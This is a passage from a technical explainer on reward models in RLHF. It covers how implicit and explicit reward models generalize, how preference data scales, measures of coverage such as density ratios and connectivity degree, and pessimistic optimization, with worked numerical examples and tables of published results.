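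If wrong reversals are rare, even the best model changes its ranking on only about 40% of response pairs. On the rest, it prefers the same response whether the user is a lawyer or a youth worker. Some judges fell below 50% because they scored each response with a whole number from 1 to 10, so two responses can tie, and the benchmark counts ties as errors.

Zhou and Li also wrote two paraphrases of every prompt and checked whether a model ranked the four responses in the same order each time. The Skywork model did so in 58% of cases and Qwen3-235B in only 16%. Part of this gap may come from shuffling the responses before Qwen3-235B ranked them. Consistency is a poor goal by itself, because a score that ignores the prompt would reach 100%.

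The benchmark covers only style, and language models wrote both the prompts and the responses. Other models filtered them, and Zhou and Li checked a random 20% by hand. Two of the responses probably suit some prompts almost equally well, so perfect accuracy may be impossible. But ambiguity cannot easily explain the seven-point difference between the two Tulu models in the table, which are built on the same backbone.

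### Explicit and implicit reward models

The weaker Tulu model is an implicit reward model, a policy trained with direct preference optimization. Its reward for a response is τ log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), which measures how much more likely the response has become. An explicit reward model instead applies a linear layer to the embedding. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds, trained from the same language models with the same data and loss.

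For an explicit model with a fixed embedding, their analysis gives a simple formula for what one comparison does to another prompt. Let z be the embedding of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and let z′ be the difference for a new pair. One training step on the first pair changes the reward difference for the new pair by

η · g · (z · z′),

where η is the step size and g is the probability that the model gave to the rejected response. In the earlier example with two entries, accuracy and length, the two emails differed by (2, −1). If η = 0.1 and g = 0.5, the history comparison (1, 0) raises the reward difference between the emails by 0.1, and the recipe comparison (0, 1) lowers it by 0.05. The words in the responses matter only through their effect on the embedding.

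An implicit model's reward depends directly on the specific words in a response. Raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of the alternatives at that point, including synonyms, so training can lower the reward of a response that means the same as the chosen one. Razin and colleagues prove an extreme case of this: with one-token responses and fixed embeddings, the implicit model gives two new responses equal rewards if neither occurred in training, however long it trains. The explicit model can still rank them correctly, depending on where the embedding places them.

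In their simplest experiment, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The preferred responses always agreed and the rejected ones always disagreed. On new prompts with the same responses, explicit and implicit reward models were both 100% accurate. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit models stayed at 100%, but the implicit models fell to about 2%.

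Larger experiments with six language models, from 1 to 8 billion parameters, gave more mixed results. Razin and colleagues trained the models on either UltraFeedback, which covers general chat, or RewardMATH, which contains correct and incorrect solutions to math problems.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
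| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

In single-comparison data, a new prompt almost always comes with newly worded responses, which probably explains why the implicit models do worse even on ordinary held-out chat. Explicit models also lose almost nine points when only the wording or language changes, so their embeddings capture more than meaning. For reasons that remain unexplained, the implicit models do better on mathematics and code after chat training, so explicit models do not always generalize better.

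Another theory is that implicit models struggle because they must learn to write good responses as well as recognize them. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle whose solution is a route that visits every point of a graph once and returns to the start. Implicit models picked the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, slightly more often than explicit models, but never produced a correct route themselves.

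### What more data improves

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), by the Qwen team at Alibaba, is the largest public study of data size. The team trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers to questions on the Stack Exchange forums, using each pair once. They labeled the answer with more net votes as preferred. The format resembles single-comparison data, but each label combines many people's votes and is probably less noisy than one annotator's choice.

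More training data improved some abilities but not others. On tests with planted factual errors or off-topic answers, the loss fell as a power law for models of every size. On mathematics, coding and knowledge questions with a definite answer, the larger models improved on more of the tests than the smaller ones. On tests of human or AI judges' subjective preferences, the loss showed no clear trend. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to style, since the models became more neutral about length and formatting during training while some judges favored longer or richer answers. Models can learn what most voters agree on from fifteen million forum pairs, but not what a different group of judges likes.

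The source of the data can matter more than the topic. With 800,000 pairs from each source, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 84.4% on RewardBench after training on Stack Exchange, 77.0% after Reddit and 69.0% after Quora. Training only on the mathematics forum gave 83.3% and left accuracy on human votes from Arena almost unchanged, at 62.9% instead of 62.8%. Models trained on RewardMATH, by contrast, were close to chance on chat and code. Forum voters probably reward clarity and completeness as well as correctness, and these qualities also matter outside mathematics. Pairs that differ mainly in whether the solution is correct provide little training signal for clarity or completeness.

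Liu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion while building Skywork-Reward-V2. They trained reward models on existing public preference datasets, separately and combined, and none did better than the model trained on their curated mixture. Some judges need very little preference data. *CDRRM* (2026) trains a language model to compare responses using written criteria. Its accuracy rose between 1,000 and 3,000 training examples and then stayed flat up to 20,000, presumably because the criteria already gave the model much of the information it needed to compare responses.

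Developers ultimately care about the quality of the policy's responses, which does not necessarily improve along with ranking accuracy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measured response quality using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators, so that the researchers knew the "true" reward. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used each one to choose the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts.

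The gain in true reward closely followed a + b√(log M), where M is the number of comparisons and a and b are fitted constants. For the smallest reward model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation between datasets. Growth was similar with larger reward models and with simulated annotator noise that changed a third of the labels. The growth is slow, though faster than the theoretical rates for 4,096-dimensional embeddings would suggest. According to the formula, repeating the gain made by going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, would take a further 4,000-fold increase, to about 1.2 billion.

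The extrapolation is uncertain because a + b log M fits the smallest model almost equally well and would give a figure of 150 million. The gains are also somewhat optimistic because, for each reward model, Aouad and colleagues chose the number of candidate responses that gave the highest true reward on the test prompts, which a developer could not observe.

Every training prompt had 300 pairs, so these were not single-comparison data either. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. With one pair per prompt, 300,000 comparisons would cover 300,000 prompts. That variety might help on new prompts, but the experiment did not test it.

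The accompanying theory also doesn't explain how anything carries over. It treats the rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution, so a comparison provides no information about a response outside the dataset. The proof reaches √(log M) growth by comparing every response in a chosen set with every other. If each response occurred in only one comparison, the best policy under the theory would pick a response that had won its comparison, and its expected gain would be at most 0.56 standard deviations, however many comparisons the developer collected. The experiment did use each response in only one pair, and it tested the models on entirely new responses. Any gain there must have come from features that the new responses shared with the old ones.

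## Which predictions the comparisons support

A reward model can have a small average error on the training data but a large error on the responses a policy produces. Suppose 1% of the training pairs contain computer code, and the model's predicted reward differences are off by 2 on those pairs and by 0.1 on the rest. The root mean square error on the training data is 0.22. If the policy writes code for half of its prompts, the same reward model's error rises to 1.42.

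Coverage links these two errors. Most guarantees for a policy multiply the error on the data by a number that describes how well the data cover the policy's responses. Researchers define this number in several ways, and for the same data and policy, one definition can give infinity while another gives about 2.

### New prompts and new responses

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways a reward model's inputs can change. In a prompt shift, the new prompts come from a different distribution than the training prompts. In a response shift, the prompts are of the same kind, but a different source writes the responses.

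A prompt shift occurs when the distribution of prompts changes, for instance when a company trains a reward model on general chat and then uses it for legal questions. Nearly every new prompt is missing from single-comparison data, but that alone is not a shift, because the prompt may still come from the same distribution as the old ones, as when another user asks for help with a cover letter.

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, measured the two shifts separately. They tested a public reward model, trained on English comparisons of summaries, after translating the source texts, the summaries, or both into French, Spanish and German. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

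| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses lowered accuracy more than three times as much as translating the prompts did. LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced words at random, and found that even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than they had expected. This fits the earlier evidence that reward models make little use of the prompt.

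However, the experiment probably understates how much harm prompt shift can do. Translating a news article does not change which of two summaries is better, so a score that ignored the article would lose no accuracy. A prompt shift does more harm when people want something different on the new prompts, such as brevity instead of detail.

Lin and colleagues used more realistic shifts to compare explicit and implicit reward models. For prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. For response shift, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but had versions of Llama 3 8B write new responses, which GPT-4 compared. The implicit models did worse than the explicit ones under both shifts. But in Razin and colleagues' experiments, implicit models did better when the test moved from chat to mathematics and code, a change that affects both prompts and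 responses.

A developer can avoid prompt shift by training the policy on the same kinds of prompts that annotators saw, but response shift is unavoidable because optimization is meant to change the responses. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) includes a term for this mismatch in its error bound. The term depends on the reward model's training error and on a coverage coefficient, which developers can lower by collecting comparisons of responses closer to the policy's own.

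### The density ratio

The oldest measure of coverage compares how often the policy and the data produce the same response. Let π_D be the policy that wrote the responses in the data. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, define the coverage of a policy π as the average of

π(y | x) / π_D(y | x)

over the responses that π produces. If the two policies are identical, the average is 1. If π_D gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time, and π always gives answer B, it is 10. If π_D never gives answer B, it is infinite.

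By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average absolute error under the new policy is at most the root mean square error on the data times the square root of this average ratio. The same bound holds for pairs. In the opening example, pairs with code become 50 times as common, and the average ratio is 25.3. The bound on the average absolute error is 0.22 × √25.3 = 1.1, close to the actual value of 1.05. Replacing the average ratio with the largest ratio, 50, gives a bound on the root mean square error of 0.22 × √50 = 1.6, compared with the actual value of 1.42.

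When the prompts also change, the ratio for a prompt and its response is the prompt's ratio times the response's ratio. This product is infinite if the training distribution excludes a kind of prompt, even if the policy answers those prompts exactly as π_D would.

Steier (2025) notes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that consistent policy improvement is impossible with infinite coefficients without further assumptions. For reward models, the assumption is that responses with similar embeddings have similar rewards. The density ratio doesn't depend on embeddings, so by that measure a paraphrase that π_D would never write is completely unknown.

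### Average ratios above e^25

For language models, density ratios are usually very large. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites a graph by Bai and colleagues in which the average ratio between the policy and its starting point exceeded e^25, or about 72 billion, during RLHF training. With a ratio of this size, the bound multiplies the error on the data by about 268,000. Since the error falls at best as 1/√n, a developer would need about 72 billion times as many comparisons to offset that factor.

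Small changes in the probability of each token can produce such ratios. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio, so a divergence of 25 implies an average ratio of at least e^25. Over a response of 250 tokens, that divergence is 0.1 per token, so each chosen token has become about 10% more likely on average. Two different models can have a much larger divergence. When Ye and colleagues used Gemma-7B-it to collect data for aligning the smaller Gemma-2B-it, the average KL divergence between them was 456.4, which corresponds to a ratio of about 10^198.

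A KL penalty limits the ratio, but the limit can be large. Huang and colleagues show that if rewards lie between 0 and R and the penalty has weight τ, the best policy makes a response at most e^(R/τ) times as likely as the reference policy does. With R = 1 and τ = 0.04, this limit is also e^25.

A large density ratio shows only that one particular guarantee is useless. It does not establish the conclusion of Ye and colleagues that coverage is probably hopeless for a fixed dataset and that developers should collect comparisons during training instead. Their own theorem does not use the density ratio. Its coefficient compares the squared average error on the target responses with the average squared error on the data, for the worst preference function in the model class. If a policy learns to write "for example" wherever its predecessor wrote "for instance", the density ratio may become very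 large while this coefficient stays small, because no plausible reward function scores the two phrases very differently.

### Coverage in the embedding

For linear rewards, Zhu and colleagues measure coverage by the directions in which embeddings vary. Let Σ be the matrix of embedding differences introduced earlier, λ a small regularization constant and v a fixed reference vector. The coefficient for a policy π is

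‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (E[φ(x, π(x))] − v)‖,

where the expectation is over prompts. This extends the earlier bound for a single pair to a policy's average response. Multiplying the coefficient by the error in the fitted weights gives an upper bound on the error in the policy's estimated average reward, relative to the reward of v.

The reference vector v is necessary because comparisons measure only differences. In Zhu and colleagues' example with embeddings (1, 1) and (1, 0), the data contain only the difference (0, 1). For the policy that always gives the first response, the coefficient is about 100 when v = (0, 0) and λ = 0.0001, and it grows without limit as λ shrinks, because no comparison measures the first entry. With v = (1, 0), the embedding of the other response, the coefficient is about 1. Subtracting v changes every policy's value by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which policy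 is best.

Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common embedding in the data as v. With many prompts, it may be better to use the average embedding of a reference policy's responses to the same prompts, because any entry that depends only on the prompt then cancels exactly. The most common embedding comes from one kind of prompt, so using it may leave a difference that no comparison measured.

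### A prompt outside the data

The earlier example with two embedding entries, accuracy and length, shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose the developer collects comparisons only on history questions, recipes, tax questions and travel plans, in equal numbers. A user then asks for an email. Email prompts have zero probability under the training distribution, so the density ratio is infinite.

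For a policy that writes the first of the two candidate emails, with the second as the reference vector, the difference is again (2, −1). The inverse of Σ has rows (1.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 2.4), so the squared coefficient is

4 × 1.6 − 4 × 0.8 + 1 × 2.4 = 5.6,

and the coefficient is 2.4. If the fitted reward differences have a root mean square error of 0.3 on the training pairs, the error on the emails is at most 0.7. The model put the first email ahead by 1.26, so its true reward must also be higher.

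This conclusion holds only if accuracy and length have the same weights in emails as in recipes and tax answers. If people like long recipes but short emails, and the embedding does not record this, the prediction may be wrong even though the coefficient is still 2.4. Coverage in the embedding measures how well the data determine the weights, not whether the weights stay the same on new prompts.

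The coefficient can also be small because errors cancel between prompts. Suppose the policy faces a second email prompt equally often, where its response differs from the reference by (−2, 1). The average difference is zero, and so is the coefficient. The estimate of the policy's average reward relative to the reference is then correct whatever the weights are, but the model could still rank the responses wrongly on both prompts.

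### The connectivity degree

Pukdee and colleagues use a measure that does not allow such cancellation and also applies to neural networks. Let f and g be two reward functions that the model could represent, and let Δf and Δg be the differences they assign to a pair of responses. For training pairs P and test pairs Q, the connectivity degree is the smallest value, over all f and g, of

κ = E_P[(Δf − Δg)²] / E_Q[(Δf − Δg)²].

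If κ is small, two reward functions can nearly agree on the training data and still disagree strongly on the test data. The comparisons then cannot show which is right. If the training and test distributions are the same, κ is 1.

For linear rewards, f − g is also linear, with some weights w, and the ratio becomes wᵀΣ_P w / wᵀΣ_Q w, where Σ_P and Σ_Q are the matrices of embedding differences in the training and test pairs. Its minimum is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_Q^(−1/2) Σ_P Σ_Q^(−1/2), which corresponds to the direction in which the test pairs vary most relative to the training pairs.

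If the only test pair is the pair of emails, κ is 1/5.6 = 0.18, the inverse square of Zhu and colleagues' coefficient. With the second email prompt added, κ stays at 0.18 while their coefficient falls to zero. In general, if Q pairs the policy's responses with the reference responses and v is the average embedding of the latter, then for linear rewards without regularization

(feature-space coefficient)² ≤ 1/κ ≤ largest density ratio for pairs.

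The first inequality holds because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. The second holds because if no pair becomes more than M times as common, the average squared error grows by at most a factor of M. A bounded density ratio therefore guarantees good coverage by all three measures, but when the ratio is infinite, the other two measures can be good or bad.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) use a similar measure in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. Their measure is the smallest C for which the embeddings' covariance under the target policy is at most C times the covariance under the data policy. They show that C never exceeds the largest density ratio and may be far smaller.

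Their lower bound uses a case where embeddings cannot help. One prompt has d responses, each with its own entry in the embedding, so comparing two responses provides no information about the others. Any method that learns from n comparisons of the starting policy's responses then has a worst-case error, measured by KL divergence, at least on the order of C/n or 1/d², whichever is smaller. In this case C can grow like e^R, where R limits how far the target's weights are from the starting policy's.

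The connectivity degree also covers separate scores for each response. For one prompt with m responses, Pukdee and colleagues draw the two test responses independently and divide by the variance of f − g, which is half the denominator above. The degree is then m times the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian, the matrix that Σ becomes when every response has its own entry. On a connected graph, this is also the smallest nonzero eigenvalue. With three responses, the degree is 3 if every pair is compared equally often, 1.5 if annotators compare only A with B and B with C equally often, and 0 if they never compare C with anything. In single-comparison data, any response outside the one labeled pair disconnects its prompt's graph, so separate scores have a degree of zero for all new responses.

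### From connectivity to accuracy

Pukdee and colleagues' error bound divides a standard generalization bound by the connectivity degree. Suppose the true reward r* is in the model class and no reward exceeds B in absolute value. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted reward r̂ satisfies

E_Q[(Δr̂ − Δr*)²] ≤ (C / κ) · (1 / c_B) · (ℜ + M_B √(log(2/δ)/n)).

Here c_B = σ(2B)(1 − σ(2B)) is the smallest slope of the sigmoid, M_B = log(1 + e^(2B)) is the largest possible loss on one pair, and C is an unspecified constant. The Rademacher complexity ℜ measures how well functions in the class can fit random labels on the training pairs. The theorem also assumes that the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt come independently from two sources, like the good and bad generators described earlier.

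A second theorem turns this into a bound on accuracy, the share of test pairs that the model ranks in the right order. If the mean squared error is at most E, then for every k > 0

accuracy ≥ P_Q(|Δr*| ≥ k) − E / k².

The model can misrank a pair only if its error on that pair is at least as large as the true reward difference, or margin. The first term is the fraction of pairs with a margin of at least k, and the second is an upper bound on the fraction with an error of k or more. Suppose 90% of test pairs have a margin of at least 0.5, 60% have a margin of at least 1, and E = 0.04. Choosing k = 0.5 guarantees an accuracy of 0.9 − 0.16 = 74%. If κ were a quarter as large, E would be 0.16, and the better choice, k = 1, would guarantee only 44%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

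The error bound is large for realistic values. With B = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, it is 0.39 even if κ and C are both 1 and ℜ is zero. The bound falls only as 1/√n, so offsetting a halved κ takes four times as many comparisons. For linear rewards, a developer can get a better bound by dividing the square of Zhu and colleagues' earlier bound by κ. That square falls as 1/n, so twice as many comparisons offset a halved κ.

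Pukdee and colleagues again used 16 artificial items and a small neural network to test the theory. They varied the rejected responses from almost always very bad to almost always very good. The connectivity degree was about 4 near the middle of this range. It fell to 0.03 at the bad end and 0.006 at the good end because the data there contain only a few of the items. Accuracy was poor wherever connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy.

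Small margins explain this asymmetry better than Pukdee and colleagues' own explanation, which is that the bound is worst-case. Under a worst-case bound, low connectivity means that some reward functions are hard to learn, but perhaps not the true one. That would explain good accuracy despite low connectivity, but they observed the opposite. When they spread the true rewards evenly without changing their order, which raised the smallest margins, accuracy improved, especially with few comparisons. When they chose the rejected responses to maximize connectivity, accuracy improved only if the margins were already large.

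### Four datasets and one test set

Pukdee and colleagues also computed connectivity for real preference data. They trained a separate linear reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, using frozen embeddings from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The datasets included PKU-SafeRLHF, which concerns safety, and SHP, which contains preferences between Reddit comments. They tested all four models on UltraFeedback pairs that a Skywork-Reward-V2 model had relabeled.

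| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity to UltraFeedback | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 0.00033 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.00009 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 0.00151 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 0.00090 | 82.2% |

Neither margin nor connectivity alone predicts how the datasets rank in accuracy. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF have larger margins than SHP but lower accuracy, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to poor connectivity, since both datasets emphasize safety while UltraFeedback covers general instructions. SHP has the highest connectivity but the smallest margin, and it has lower accuracy than UltraFeedback, which has the largest margin and the second-highest connectivity. Even together, margin and connectivity don't fully explain the ranking. HH-RLHF has a larger margin and higher connectivity than PKU-SafeRLHF but slightly lower accuracy, although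 that gap is within the experiment's uncertainty.

The margins in the table also differ from those in the theorem. The table gives the reward differences that each trained model assigned, while the theorem uses the true differences on the test pairs, which are the same in all four rows because the Skywork model labeled a single test set. A reward difference of 10 corresponds to a predicted preference probability of 99.995%, far above the models' accuracy, so the size of the assigned differences may depend mostly on how long the training ran and how strongly it penalized large weights. Annotators' tastes could also explain part of the results. Crowdworkers who judged harmlessness for HH-RLHF may disagree with the Skywork model about what a good response is, and better coverage would not remove that disagreement.

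The connectivity values are also hard to interpret. By Pukdee and colleagues' definition, UltraFeedback should have a connectivity of 1 to itself, but the table gives 0.0009. Chance differences between two samples from the same source lower the value, but random matrix theory predicts about 0.07 with 4,096 embedding entries, 2,000 test pairs and normally distributed differences. A few unusual test pairs might account for the rest of the gap, or the reported values may be on a different scale. In either case, the ranking of the datasets is more informative than the values.

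If the numbers are right, they also show how much a worst-case measure can overstate the error. With κ = 0.0009, the error bound is above 400, but the squared error can never exceed 16 when rewards are between −1 and 1. The model trained on UltraFeedback still ranks 82% of the test pairs correctly. This is possible because the connectivity degree κ depends on the worst direction, even if few test pairs differ in that direction. For example, if no training pair differs in whether a response contains code, and 1% of test pairs do, κ is zero, but the model could still rank the other 99% perfectly.

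Pukdee and colleagues point out that a richer model class can lower the connectivity degree but cannot raise it, because the degree is a minimum over pairs of reward functions and a richer class contains more pairs. A developer can therefore compute it for linear rewards first. If it is low, it will be no higher for a neural network that can represent the same linear functions.

### Covering one policy or all of them

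Many theorems assume uniform coverage, which means that the comparisons measure every direction in the embedding. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) requires the differences between embeddings, not only the embeddings themselves, to cover every direction, because comparisons reveal only reward differences. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) makes a similar assumption, which it describes as standard. Under uniform coverage, enough comparisons determine the reward of every policy, so a developer can optimize the fitted reward directly.

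The assumption is hard to meet in high dimensions. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) argue that real data rarely meet it, because limited prompt diversity confines the embeddings to a low-dimensional surface. Even if the embeddings vary in every direction, their smallest variance is at most 1/d when their length is at most 1, because their variances in d perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. The paper's theorem for this case requires more than 128·d/σ² prompts, ignoring a logarithmic factor, where σ is the smallest variance. With d = 4,096 and σ = 1/d, this is about 9 trillion prompts.

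Li and colleagues therefore also analyze a weaker condition, which requires the part of any embedding outside the directions already covered to shrink toward zero as the dataset grows. The data may then never determine all the weights, but the policy's shortfall still decreases roughly as 1/√n. Their analysis assumes training on true rewards instead of comparisons, so it applies to the third step of RLHF and does not establish how many comparisons the reward model needs.

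Single-policy coverage requires only that the data cover one good policy. Suppose the embedding in the email example has a third entry that records whether a response contains code, and that this entry is the same for both responses in every training pair. Uniform coverage then fails because Σ has a zero eigenvalue. If neither email contains code, the policy that writes the first email still has a coefficient of 2.4, while a policy that answers emails with code has an infinite coefficient.

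Huang and colleagues cite a guarantee for offline learning in which the learned policy falls short of any chosen policy π by at most the order of e^(2R) · Cov / √n, where Cov is the average density ratio of π to the data. The guarantee for an online method they also discuss depends instead on a worst-case coefficient, a maximum over all prompts, responses and policies in the class. Like the offline guarantee, Zhu and colleagues' guarantee holds against any single policy, not just the best one, so if the data cover a good policy, the learned policy will do nearly as well as that one.

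Ordinary maximum likelihood does not provide this protection. If the fit sets the undetermined weight on code to a large positive value, a policy that maximizes the fitted reward will answer emails with code, even though the data cover a better policy. Guarantees that need only single-policy coverage therefore rely on algorithms that penalize uncertain rewards.

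## Pessimism and KL regularization when the reward is uncertain

Pessimism means judging a policy by the lowest reward consistent with the data. If no training pair shows whether people like code in an email, a pessimistic developer assumes they dislike it, so training doesn't reward the policy for including it. The usual KL penalty also discourages unfamiliar responses, but it doesn't depend on how well the comparisons determine their rewards. Theorists disagree about whether a developer needs both.

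### Scoring each policy by its worst case

For linear rewards, Zhu and colleagues turn pessimism into an algorithm with four steps:

1. Fit the weights θ̂ to the comparisons by maximum likelihood.
2. Draw a confidence ellipsoid around θ̂, which contains every θ with ‖θ − θ̂‖_(Σ+λI) ≤ f. The radius f is the error bound from their Lemma 3.1, so the ellipsoid contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ. It is long in directions in which the training pairs rarely differ.
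3. Score each policy by the lowest average reward, relative to the reference vector v, that any weights in the ellipsoid give it:

   Ĵ(π) = θ̂·(E[φ(x, π(x))] − v) − f · ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2)(E[φ(x, π(x))] − v)‖.

4. Choose the policy with the highest score.

The first term in step 3 is the ordinary estimate, and the second is the radius times the policy's coverage coefficient from the previous section. In the email example with f = 0.3, the first email leads the second by 1.26 on the fitted weights and by 1.26 − 0.71 = 0.55 in the worst case, so the algorithm still chooses the first. If a third email contains code but otherwise matches the first, and the fit happens to give code a weight of 5, its fitted lead over the second email is 6.26. But no training pair differs in code, so with λ = 0.0001 the third email's coverage coefficient is 100 and its worst-case lead is about −24.

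Theorem 3.2 bounds how much average true reward J the chosen policy π̂ loses compared with the best policy π*. With probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ) · Λ,

where Λ is the coverage coefficient of π*. The proof is short. If the ellipsoid contains the true weights, the true value of π̂ is at least its worst-case score. That score is at least the score of π*, because otherwise the algorithm would have chosen π*. And the score of π* is at most 2fΛ below its true value. The coverage of other policies never enters, because poor coverage can only make their scores too low.

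The guarantee is weak for realistic data. With LB = 1, d = 4,096 and C = 1, 40,000 comparisons give a radius of about 3.0. A coefficient of 2.4 then gives a bound of 7, although no two rewards can differ by more than 2. With this radius, the algorithm would reject any policy with a coefficient above 0.67, so a developer would probably get the reference policy back. With 26 million comparisons, the bound falls to 0.29.

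No other method can do much better in the worst case. Zhu and colleagues prove that for d > 6, Λ ≥ 2 and n at least on the order of dΛ², every method loses at least on the order of Λ√(d/n) on some problem whose coefficient is at most Λ. This lower bound matches the upper bound up to a constant, as long as reward differences are small enough that γ is not tiny.

Their hard case has d/3 prompts, each with its own embedding entries and three responses. Annotators mostly compare the second response with the third. Only a fraction 2/Λ² of the comparisons involve the first response, which may be slightly better or worse than the second. Each prompt occurs many times, but n different prompts of d/3 unrelated kinds would produce the same differences. With d = 4,096 and 40,000 comparisons in total, each kind would have about 29 comparisons.

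### One wrong label that more data doesn't correct

Greedy optimization maximizes the fitted reward without a penalty. Zhu and colleagues construct a four-response example in which it fails at every sample size.

Suppose the first embedding entry records whether a response contains code, the second records whether it includes a worked example, and the third is zero for every response. The true weights are −1 for code and 0.1 for a worked example. Annotators make n − 1 comparisons between a code response with a worked example and a code response without one. They make only one comparison between code and plain text, neither with a worked example.

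Code wins that single comparison with probability σ(−1), or 27%. When it does, maximum likelihood makes the weight on code about as large as the limit on the weights allows, because no other comparison measures it. That maximum is 1.36 for B = 2 and large n. The table shows the result for n = 10,000 and a radius of 4/√n, or about two standard errors for the weight on worked examples.

| Response | True reward | Fitted reward | Coverage coefficient | Worst-case score |
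|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, worked example | −0.9 | 1.46 | 100 | −2.5 |
| Code only | −1.0 | 1.36 | 100 | −2.6 |
| Plain text only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain text, worked example | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.06 |

Greedy optimization picks code with a worked example 27% of the time and loses 1.0 when it does, so the expected loss is about 0.27 however large n becomes. Zhu and colleagues state a looser lower bound of 0.1 for every n > 1. Their proof covers only n above 500, but a direct check of smaller samples gives a loss of at least 0.2.

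With enough comparisons, pessimism picks the best response, which is plain text with a worked example. Only one of the n comparisons gives information about code, so the coefficient for the code responses grows as √n, which cancels the shrinking radius and keeps their penalty at 4. The penalty for plain text with a worked example shrinks as 1/√n, which gives the guarantee its rate. Below about 1,600 comparisons, that penalty exceeds 0.1, and pessimism will typically pick plain text alone, whose reward is only 0.1 lower.

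The n comparisons could also come from n different prompts. A large single-comparison dataset may contain many rare differences like this one, each with only one or two labels. If ten undesirable features each had one label and a true weight of −1, the chance that at least one of them looked desirable would be 96%. Greedy optimization would then favor any feature that looked desirable.

### A guarantee for the average prompt

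The penalty in step 3 applies to the embedding averaged over prompts, where differences can cancel, as they did for the two email prompts in the previous section. Theorem 3.2 therefore gives a guarantee for the policy's average reward but not for its reward on particular prompts.

Suppose half of the prompts ask for a legal letter and half for a birthday card. The embedding records accuracy and formality. The data establish that accuracy has a weight of 1, but no training pair differs in formality. A policy writes letters that differ from the reference response by (0.1, 1) and cards that differ by (0.1, −1). The average difference is (0.1, 0), so formality affects neither the estimate nor the penalty. The algorithm predicts a gain of 0.1 and, with enough data on accuracy, ranks this policy above the reference.

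If the true weight on formality is 2, the letters improve by 2.1 and the cards get worse by 1.9. The average gain is 0.1, as predicted, but annotators would prefer the reference card 87% of the time. The prediction also depends on the mix of prompts. If cards later make up 80% of them, the average gain of 0.1 becomes a loss of 1.1.

A developer could instead apply the penalty to each prompt separately, using a reference response to the same prompt in place of v. This needs no additional confidence level because all prompts share one weight vector. If the ellipsoid contains the true weights, the worst-case score is valid for every prompt at once. The loss on each prompt is then at most 2f times the coefficient of the best response to that prompt. In the example, the algorithm would reject both the formal letter and the informal card.

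The drawback is a much larger penalty. The length of an average vector is at most the average length of the vectors, and in 4,096 dimensions it may be far smaller. For a typical training pair, the coefficient is about 64 (see the section on linear models). Even with f = 0.3, the penalty would be about 19, and the algorithm would reject almost every change from the reference. Single-comparison data can therefore support a claim about a policy's average reward with far fewer comparisons than a claim about each response would need.

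The averaged penalty is also hard to use with a language model, because the best response to one prompt depends on how the policy responds to other prompts. Most practical methods penalize each response separately.

### Pessimism as imitation

Neural rewards have no simple confidence ellipsoid. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty already serves as a rough form of pessimism, since it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive a more specific method. They let an adversary choose the reward function and look for the policy that maximizes

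min over r of { ω · ( E[r(x, y) − r(x, y₀)] − ωₖ ) + L(r) }, with ωₖ = τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

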